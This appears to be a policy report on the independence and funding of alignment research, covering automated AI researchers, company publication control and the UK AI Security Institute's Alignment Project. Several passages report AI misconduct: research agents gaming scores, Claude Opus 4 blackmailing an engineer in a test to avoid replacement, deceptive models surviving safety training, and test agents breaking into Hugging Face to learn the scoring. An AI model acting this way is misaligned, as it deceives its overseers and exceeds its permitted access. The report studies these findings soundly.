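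But the lag grows over the course of a project. Hao and colleagues' median project took 123 days, also about four months, so a researcher who starts with the best open-weight model available will publish results about a system comparable to the closed models of eight months earlier. If a dangerous tendency first appears at a certain level of capability, the developer may have sold and replaced a model with that tendency before an outsider finishes studying the first open-weight model to show it.

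Epoch AI's four-month figure also compares only released models. Developers work on their next model before the public sees it, so their own researchers are more than four months ahead.

Open-weight models would leave other questions unanswered even if the lag fell to zero. An open-weight model from Alibaba differs from Claude or GPT in its training data and post-training, so studying it cannot establish whether a particular closed model deceives its users, or why. Open releases usually include the finished weights but not the earlier checkpoints, so researchers cannot use them to trace how a behaviour developed. A downloaded model also lacks the monitors and filters around a commercial product, so it cannot be used to test whether those work. The capability score does not capture these differences because it measures how well models perform, not how alike they are.

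### Automated researchers

Companies are also starting to use their models as researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that agents had outperformed people in research on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) described a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into accepting a harmful request).

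For each fault, Chen and colleagues picked a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Some agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results on a shared forum and build on them. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code for violations.

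Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

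The agents improved the scores for all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap by Anthropic's account. The top method for each fault also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Most of the gains also appeared in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

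For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's most striking figure is for deception, where its automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

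Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people had one attempt each and never saw how their ideas performed. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at frontier developers might also have done better than the 28 who took part. The experiment does show that agents can try a very large number of reasonable ideas and that some of them work.

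It also covers only faults that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others, including Irving, that automated research could be dangerous where people cannot easily judge the results, because errors would go unnoticed. Even here, where the faults can be measured, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

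This kind of automation could help outsiders when the models are small. Anthropic has published the code. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours would cost under $1,000, which a university group could afford even if it could never hire five more researchers. Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, so an academic with four suitable GPUs could finish in less than a day, not counting scoring time.

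The balance shifts towards developers when the work moves to larger models and harder faults. According to the available headcounts, outside organisations now have more safety researchers than developers do, but that advantage shrinks if a company can use its GPUs to run models that do research. Progress would then be limited by the compute available to test ideas rather than by the supply of ideas. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each test for them will take much longer than half an hour. Developers can also use their strongest models as researchers before anyone else has access to them.

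Chen and colleagues' last experiment also depended on access. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison somewhat favors Sonnet's method, because Sonnet was working to improve the Petri score and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

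Anthropic says the result is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. Nobody outside the company can check that figure without the details of the procedure, or repeat the experiment without the checkpoint. Chen did the research through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Wen is at Berkeley, so outside researchers can take part in such work, but Anthropic decided whether they could use the model.

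## What independence means and what company research puts at risk

Research can be independent of a company in four ways. It has independence of agenda if the researchers choose their own questions, and independence of publication if nobody with a stake in the result can stop or delay its release. It has independence of judgement if the researchers' income does not depend on the answer, and independence of verification if somebody else can repeat the work.

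Researchers can have some of these forms of independence without the others. A professor with a grant from OpenAI might choose the question and publish freely but still hope for another grant. An Anthropic employee could be free to publish anything but unable to give readers the model the paper describes. Premise 3, that company research lacks forms of independence that matter, therefore combines four claims, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

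### Agenda

A company can narrow its research without forbidding anything. Managers decide which teams can hire and how much compute each one gets. A researcher whose idea may take five years to develop has to compete for staff and compute with colleagues whose work could go into the next model.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to find out which topics companies neglect. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked for one of the three, and assigned each paper to the topic that fitted it best.

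| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving training from human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

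Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues also asked whether research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. Work on human feedback can do all three, though they expected companies to prefer ready-to-use methods such as RLHF over speculative ones such as debate. The benefit to companies of interpretability is less obvious. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that its history and values may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

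They picked out three topics that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to study. One was model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so they can test remedies. Studying them teaches a company little about building a better product. It could also alarm customers, encourage regulation and, if a product later caused harm, help show that the company had known of the danger.

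The second topic was the safety of interacting AI systems. When systems from several developers cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so each developer has less reason to study the risk. The third was safety by design, the search for alternatives to today's AI systems whose safety would be easier to establish, ideally by mathematical proof, but this work is unlikely to improve a developer's next product.

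Some of the gaps in the table come from the search. Google DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed such papers for reasons as minor as a title without the right keyword. An error in the code had also left relevant papers out of an earlier version of the study. More seriously, Delaney and colleagues did not sort any university or nonprofit papers in the same way. Two topics account for 50 of the 80 company papers, but research outside companies may be just as concentrated.

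Research that companies neglect may also be done elsewhere. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, had already committed £59 million to a programme on one form of safety by design.

The table is out of date on at least two topics, and later counts can't update it directly because they use other categories. Control had no papers in the 2024 count, but Irving told 80,000 Hours that it is now part of how the leading companies plan to catch bad behaviour. Companies have also done more with model organisms, despite the weak incentives. In March 2025, Anthropic described training a model to pursue a hidden goal so that other teams could practise finding it. Delaney and colleagues left the values of companies' staff and leaders out of their forecast, which may be one reason it was wrong.

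More recently, the founders of Resolution, Irving's new nonprofit, have complained that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. In their view, companies mainly react to problems by training a model, looking for bad behaviour and adjusting the training. This may work without giving companies any idea of when it will stop working. One of the founders' two reasons for staying independent is that someone who joins a company to try something different may find it hard to resist urgent work on current models.

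Debate is an example of what a purely empirical programme might miss. Irving says that when today's models debate, their accuracy collapses after a few turns, whereas people can keep up a debate for hours. Experiments on current models therefore cannot show what would happen in a debate with hundreds of steps, but a theorist can study that case on paper by assuming more capable debaters. Irving thinks companies neglect some known obstacles partly because those obstacles do not yet appear in experiments.

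Irving's account of an old disagreement with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, suggests how a company researcher might reply. In 2018 or 2019, when both men worked at OpenAI, Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as it became more capable. If he was right, experiments on the strongest available models are the best guide to the next ones, and a company has good reason to concentrate on such experiments. Irving considers them much less informative because he expects a sudden change when models pass human ability. People's views on how narrow the research is therefore depend partly on how they expect AI to develop.

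It also depends on what counts as a separate bet. Irving himself says the companies have chosen quite different technical approaches to safeguards and character training. OpenAI puts more weight on models that defer to people, while Anthropic puts more on models that understand good and bad behaviour for themselves. Irving sees these as two versions of the same mixture of character training, self-supervision and monitoring, but someone who thinks the choice between them will decide whether alignment succeeds would see two bets.

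Resolution's founders have an interest in this argument, since they are raising money to do what they say companies leave undone. They also admit that the same pressure towards uniformity could affect their own organisation, and that people inside companies are better placed to tackle some problems. Leaving a company doesn't remove all outside influence on the research agenda either, as Resolution has started with a single funder. The claim that companies neglect theory is credible, because several people who have worked in them make it and the companies have no large theory teams. But no available count shows that company research as a whole is narrower than everyone else's.

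### Publication

An employer can require its researchers to get approval before they publish, and it can refuse or take a long time to decide. Delay matters because the field moves quickly. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so by the time a paper held back for six months comes out, anyone may be able to download a free model that roughly matches the one it describes.

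In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals.

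Some of the reported decisions went beyond protecting trade secrets. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). When a company withholds unfavorable findings about its own models or a rival's, outsiders have a harder time judging which model is safer. These articles all retell the same newspaper report, so they do not corroborate one another. The report covers AI research in general and gives no figure for alignment papers.

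The evidence that Google delayed the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not come from anonymous sources. Developers usually publish a model card, which describes a model and the results of its safety tests. On 2 April 2025, after Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it had not appeared. OpenAI had also been weeks late with the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges over the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

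People were using the model before they could read the test results, and Google alone decided how long they waited. This was a delay rather than a cover-up, and there is no sign that the company skipped the tests.

The disputes at OpenAI involve research on subjects other than alignment. Tom Cunningham, who studied the economic effects of AI, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on *WIRED*'s reporting. At least one other member of his team left. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

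OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects. He added that because OpenAI itself puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

Kwon may have meant that OpenAI should offer solutions along with bad news, which is reasonable, or that it should publish bad news only when it has a solution. The reporting line is clearer. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). A research team that reports to the executive in charge of the company's public image does not have independence of publication, even if he never blocks a paper.

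Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, had made a milder complaint when he left in October 2024. He wrote that so many people now reviewed the company's output that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was also disbanding his team, which worked on readiness for much more capable AI. A prominent company can slow down research simply by being cautious about everything that carries its name, even if it isn't trying to hide bad results.

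Companies have also limited what people could say after they left. In 2024 a group of whistleblowers said that OpenAI had used non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticising a former employer, to keep staff from raising concerns (Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). By then, OpenAI had told former staff that it would not enforce the agreements. Resolution also wants independence because it fears this kind of pressure. If its research finds only obstacles to alignment, its founders want to be free to say so loudly, and they think that is easier from outside a company.

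Companies have good reasons to withhold some work. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model can help people attack it, and that many safety methods also make a model more capable, so publishing them helps competitors. Some research stays private only because nobody wants to spend a month writing it up.

Companies also publish findings that make them look bad. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after standard safety training, which cast doubt on methods the company used. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to paying customers in May 2025, it published a report describing a fictional test scenario in which the model usually tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

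This is strong evidence against the claim that companies publish only good news. It is weaker evidence of how many results they hold back, because nobody outside the companies can count those. An alarming finding about AI in general may harm a company less than evidence that a competitor's model is better, and may even make the company's own model look powerful. So there is good evidence that companies control when and whether results appear, but almost none about how often they have used that control to suppress a finding about alignment.

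### Judgement

A company researcher's salary comes from selling the models that the researcher studies. Many researchers also own shares in the company, so a finding that delayed a major release could cost them money. This can bias even honest researchers, because research involves many small decisions, such as which test to run, when to stop looking and how strongly to word a conclusion, and people may lean towards the answer that suits them without noticing.

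Commercial deadlines can have a similar effect. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the release of GPT-4o, that OpenAI staff had nine days to test the model's safety. Testers with less time are less likely to find a reason to delay a release.

The best-measured parallel is in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. It reports risk ratios. A risk ratio is how often something happens in company-sponsored studies divided by how often it happens in the others, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

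| What the studies reported | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the studies without company sponsorship found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence for this ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. We can learn almost nothing from the figure for harms, because its interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3.

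Company-sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on the standard checks for bias. They did better on blinding (a ratio of 1.25), which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something these checks do not cover, which may be the design of the comparison. For example, a company could run a trial that passes every check but compares its new drug with too small a dose of an old one, making the new drug look better than it is.

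Alignment researchers can make a similar choice when they pick a benchmark. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design safety evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Hiring an outside firm might not solve this, because the firm may worry about losing business to someone with easier tests. The same problem arises when companies pay their own auditors. Moving research to a university, or to a public fund that takes company money, does not by itself remove the sponsor's influence. The medical figures support this caution, since Lundh and colleagues counted studies that companies only partly funded as company-sponsored.

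The parallel is weaker in another respect. Lundh and colleagues could compare company-sponsored studies with many others, but for a closed frontier model there may be no outside study of the same question. Without one, nobody can calculate an equivalent ratio.

AI developers also have different incentives from drug companies. A drug company almost always wants its drug to work, and it usually needs favourable trials before it can sell the drug. An AI developer can generally release a model without a favourable alignment paper, so less money depends on any one study. It may also gain from finding a fault in its own model, because it can fix the fault before customers complain, and a striking result can help attract staff. The medical evidence is most relevant when a company reports that its own remedy works. Anthropic's claim that an automated method was 15,000 times more efficient than its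 usual alignment procedure is closer to that case than its report of a model attempting blackmail.

Who stays at an AI company may influence its judgement as much as money does. Irving suggested to 80,000 Hours that company staff are subject to an "evaporative cooling effect", in which people who doubt that good behaviour will carry over to far more capable models tend to leave, so those who remain are more optimistic on average. His disagreement with Amodei supports this explanation over a purely financial one, because it began before OpenAI had a successful chatbot to sell. A company with sincerely optimistic staff could still underestimate the risk, and paying outsiders more would not change that.

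Selection and money can also bias researchers outside AI companies. Those who leave companies because they are worried will tend to be more pessimistic than those who stay, and a nonprofit whose donors believe that alignment is hard has some incentive to reach the same conclusion. Having researchers with different employers and funders helps because they are less likely to be biased in the same direction.

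### Verification

Researchers can check a study by repeating it on the same model or by testing whether its result holds for a different one. Outsiders can often do the second kind of check with an open-weight model. If the study required access to a closed model's internals or changes to its training, only the developer and people it gives access to can repeat it on the same model.

In 2024, interpretability researchers at Anthropic looked inside one of the company's medium-sized models and identified patterns of activity, which they call features, that correspond to ideas such as deception, bias and unsafe code. Strengthening or weakening a feature could change the model's behaviour. An outsider can try the same method on an open-weight model and may find similar features. If the method fails there, the outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic made a mistake or the two models are different.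 Even a success would not show that Anthropic correctly labelled the features in its own model.

The same difficulty affects claims about how often a model misbehaved during training, which training step caused the problem, and whether a new method fixed it at full scale. Readers can check the reasoning and statistics in a paper that makes such claims, but they have to trust the data. Even tests that need only a public account may become impossible to repeat, because developers change models and eventually withdraw them.

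Companies can reduce the problem by releasing what they safely can, as Anthropic did with the code for its automated researchers. They can also let someone else check their work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

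Each company published some results that favoured a competitor, the kind of comparison that Google DeepMind had reportedly held back. Each also had a commercial reason to look hard for the other's faults, which company staff may lack when they test their own models. But neither could inspect the other's weights or training, and each could expect the other to answer harsh criticism with harsh criticism. Two companies with similar methods and optimism may also overlook the same problems.

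In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI published its own account, and in August so did two nonprofits, METR, which tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI control. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at discovering how the test's scoring worked rather than stealing the answers.

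To learn this, investigators needed records of what the agents had done, which they could not have obtained by prompting a public chatbot. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigation is good evidence that a company can let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure and publish what they find. But the circumstances were unusual, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and OpenAI could not have kept it secret. Investigating one incident is also different from repeating a company's research or choosing which of its failures to study.

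Of the four losses, the loss of verification has the strongest support. It occurs because companies keep their models private, whatever the motives of the people who work there, and it affects even research that a company publishes in full. Control over publication has the next strongest support, since companies plainly have it, but its effect on alignment research is hard to measure. The evidence that company research narrows the agenda is mostly an old count and the opinions of people who have worked in companies. The best statistics are on biased judgement, but they come from medicine.

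Premise 3 therefore holds, though more for checking results than for choosing what to study. A public institute could restore much of the independence of agenda, publication and judgement by paying researchers who do not answer to a company, but it would also need access to the models to restore independent verification.

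## What public grants and public computing can buy

A government can fund researchers and lend them computers without any developer's agreement. Funding and computing are therefore the easier half of premise 4, and AISI has tried to supply both. Its main program is the Alignment Project, which OpenAI describes as one of the largest dedicated efforts to fund independent alignment research. The project has awarded 60 grants in a single round. AISI planned a second round for summer 2026 but later decided it was unlikely to happen that year.

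### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its first backers included public bodies in Britain and Canada, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Amazon and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could get grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits. Start-ups could also seek private investment.

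The fund's smallest grant was £50,000, and researchers anywhere in the world could apply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* includes work on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. The fund therefore covers control research as well as alignment in the narrow sense.

Applicants to the Alignment Project began with a short proposal. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), known as research sponsors, judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Applicants who passed then spent three or four weeks improving their plans with a sponsor. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors stayed off the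 panel so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped to write.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI shortlisted 101 and the fund accepted 60, or about 7% of applications. The first screening therefore rejected about 700 applications, and the independent panel and board rejected about 40. The timetable in AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. If AISI kept to it, the sponsors had to read about 160 proposals each working day. Reading at that speed may favour applicants whose names or ideas the reader already knows, which would work against the fund's aim of attracting newcomers.

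In February 2026 the government announced winners from eight countries. OpenAI, Microsoft and several other backers had joined, and the total had grown to over £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute was telling applicants, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

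One possible reason is that the people who ran the fund were leaving. AISI's alignment team had managed it, and two of Resolution's founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from that team. Irving and several other AISI researchers also left for Resolution, though Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would stay on as an adviser. AISI still has an Alignment Red Team, but MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* describes its work as testing models for dangerous tendencies and does not mention grants. It is unclear who now runs the fund. This also matters to existing grant-holders, because AISI had told them to expect monthly calls with a research sponsor.

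### What the grants pay for

The 60 projects draw on mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other subjects. Several are quite unlike the work that companies publish.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks the sources and reliability of information on the web so that the model can separate facts from opinions. Another part has one component that proposes hypotheses and a second that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, in the hope that it will have no hidden aims. The design depends on the messages accurately showing how the components reached their conclusions, which researchers cannot assume even with today's models. LawZero's approach is a form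 of safety by design, the topic of only two of the 80 company papers in the 2024 count by Delaney and colleagues.

The economists Dirk Bergemann, at Yale, and Stephen Morris, at MIT, lead a project on incentives that will apply their field, mechanism design, to AI systems. Mechanism design studies how to write rules that produce a good result even when people have private information and their own aims. The project will also look at memory. A developer can often decide what an AI system remembers, whereas an employer cannot make an employee forget a conversation. For example, a developer might test the same system many times without letting it learn from one test how to behave in the next.

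At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights can do equally well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If this holds for large models, developers might steer training away from a simple solution that only looks aligned and towards a more complicated one that is aligned. The project will test the method at a meaningful scale, so it needs computing as well as salaries.

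Other grants are closer to work that companies already do. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a two-year project on whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that can tell might behave well only during the test, which would make the companies' own safety results less trustworthy. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is working on a general mathematical account of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of what data a system needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences (Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*).

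None of the three projects AISI chose to describe appears to need a developer's private model. This fits the earlier finding that theory and research on open models are easiest for outsiders. The fund pays more people to do such research, including economists and physicists who might never have worked on alignment, but it does not by itself make other kinds of alignment research possible.

It also has a weakness as a way to restore lost verification, because a proposal must pass all five criteria, and the one on innovation requires originality beyond "incremental improvements to existing work". Repeating a company's experiment to check the result is useful because it repeats earlier work. An applicant could probably meet the criterion by testing an existing method in a new way, but a proposal only to repeat a study would be harder to justify.

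Few results have appeared, which is unsurprising because many projects were planned to run for up to two years. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), received funding from the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Midtraining comes between the long first training run and post-training. Researchers can use it to train a model on documents about how an AI system should behave, before the model learns to act as an assistant.

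Companies were already studying this subject. The paper cites a March 2026 OpenAI article on how far the effects of alignment midtraining extend. The paper is therefore weak support for premise 5, which requires findings that companies would not have produced. An outside test of a method that companies are considering still has value, even if they are testing it too.

### How far £27 million goes

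The 60 projects share £27 million, an average grant of £450,000. If the total includes Amazon's £5 million of computing credits, the average in cash is about £367,000.

A grant buys far more research time in a university than in a company, if the university can find people who want to do the work. The average grant would pay the salary Anthropic advertised for one alignment researcher in London for less than two years. It would pay a postdoctoral researcher for about 12 years at Epoch AI's ballpark figure of $50,000 a year, before the university's overheads. ELLIS's grant supports five full-time researchers for two years. If ELLIS received the usual maximum of £1 million, each year of a researcher's time cost at most £100,000.

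The fund is small compared with what companies spend. Its £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years, and at that rate the fund would last about seven months.

The terms limit what grant-holders can do with the money. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, and that others last six months to two years. A professor who must recruit a postdoc could lose much of a six-month grant before the work began. When applicants raised this at a webinar, AISI replied that they could include recruitment time in their plans.

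The fund also pays monthly in arrears, after grant-holders report their progress, though it can make one advance payment in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries until the money arrives more easily than a nonprofit with three staff can. Grants can pay for access to computers, but not for equipment that would mainly be useful after the project ends, so a group cannot use a grant to build up its own stock of GPUs.

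### How much computing £5 million buys

Cloud prices vary with the type of GPU and the length of the contract. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives a figure that helps to set a lower limit. Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer that the university built and runs, cost the government £225 million. It has 5,448 GPUs. If all of them ran without a break for five years, they would provide about 239 million GPU-hours:

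5,448 GPUs × 24 hours × 365 days × 5 years ≈ 239 million GPU-hours

Dividing £225 million by this total gives about 94p per GPU-hour, without allowing for electricity, repairs or downtime. A commercial supplier also needs a profit, so the table starts at £1 and shows two higher prices. These are round numbers for illustration, and Amazon's actual rates may differ.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for £5 million | Average for each of 60 projects | Equivalent time on all of Isambard-AI |
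|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 5 million | 83,000 | 38 days |
| £2 | 2.5 million | 42,000 | 19 days |
| £4 | 1.25 million | 21,000 | 10 days |

The median academic project in the survey by Hao and colleagues had about 11,800 GPU-hours. If the 60 projects split the credits equally, each could buy nearly twice that much, even at £4 per GPU-hour. Some of the 60 are mostly theoretical and need little computing, which leaves more for the others.

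At £2 per GPU-hour, a share of 42,000 GPU-hours would keep an eight-GPU server busy for about seven months. Eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold Qwen3-235B, the open-weight model that was too large for the four GPUs a typical academic has. A university group could spend half a year studying the internals of a large open-weight model without compressing it. Alternatively, it could retrain a small model more than 80,000 times, for half an hour each time. Anthropic's automated researchers did this about 150 times for each fault. The share would be ample for post-training experiments on small and medium open-weight models.

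The fund's £5 million of Amazon computing credits cannot pay for reinforcement learning at the scale of a frontier developer. If one project received all the credits and paid £2 per GPU-hour, it could buy 2.5 million GPU-hours, which a company with 100,000 GPUs could match in 25 hours. The project would also have no frontier model to train, because the credits do not include the weights of Claude or GPT. The fund can offer credits for companies' public interfaces, but these give no access to the weights either.

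### Public supercomputers

Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded British supercomputers. AISI can arrange for alignment researchers to use it.

Geodesic Research, a small British nonprofit, used public computing for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Its researchers write that the work was "made possible only by" AISI's decision to give them access to Isambard-AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave them credits to use the companies' models for writing training data and judging results, and Coefficient Giving helps fund the organisation.

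This is better evidence for premise 4 than the size of any fund, because the researchers say they could not have done the study without a large computer. But it is only one case, and researchers thanking a sponsor have good reason to overstate how much it helped.

Alignment researchers have to share the AI Research Resource with users whom the government may value more. Sovereign AI, the government's £500 million fund for British start-ups, offers each company up to a million GPU-hours on it. That is nearly eight days of the whole Isambard-AI supercomputer, or about 24 times what an equal share of Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project would buy at £2 per GPU-hour. The government has named six start-ups that would receive computing time. If each took the maximum, they would use six million GPU-hours, more than twice what all the Alignment Project's credits would buy at that price. Britain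 evidently has enough public computing for much larger alignment experiments, if ministers wanted to use it that way.

The United States has a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024. Government agencies and companies contribute computing, and researchers apply for a share. The scheme is meant for AI research and education in general, so alignment projects compete with work on medicine, climate and other fields.

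The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models on shared computers. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes a model's internal activity, sends it to the service, and gets the results back. Someone with a laptop can therefore do interpretability research on a model too large for their university's GPUs, and many users can share one copy of the model. The service is less useful for retraining models, and it cannot offer the weights that companies keep private.

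In terms of funding and computing, premise 4 holds for a wide range of research on theory and open-weight models. It fails for full-scale training, and a much larger grant would solve only part of that problem.

### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is 21% of the Alignment Project's £27 million, enough for about 12 average grants. If Amazon's credits count towards the total and researchers use them all, OpenAI and Amazon together would account for 39%. The launch announcements give no figures for Anthropic or Microsoft, so companies' total share could be higher. A grant-holder who finds a serious fault in one of these companies' models may wonder whether publishing it will hurt their next grant application.

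The selection process offers some protection against funders' influence. AISI's sponsors chose the shortlist, and a panel independent of them assessed the final proposals. OpenAI says that its money did not influence the process and only increased the number of projects that could go ahead. The dates support this. Applications closed in September 2025, and reviewers had already assessed many of them when OpenAI announced its grant in February, so the grant could not have influenced what people proposed in the first round.

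However, Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the beginning, and AISI's rules let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. A company could use this rule to avoid paying for research that might embarrass it, and the project would then need another backer. There is no sign that any company did so, but the rule makes the fund less independent than the panel alone would suggest.

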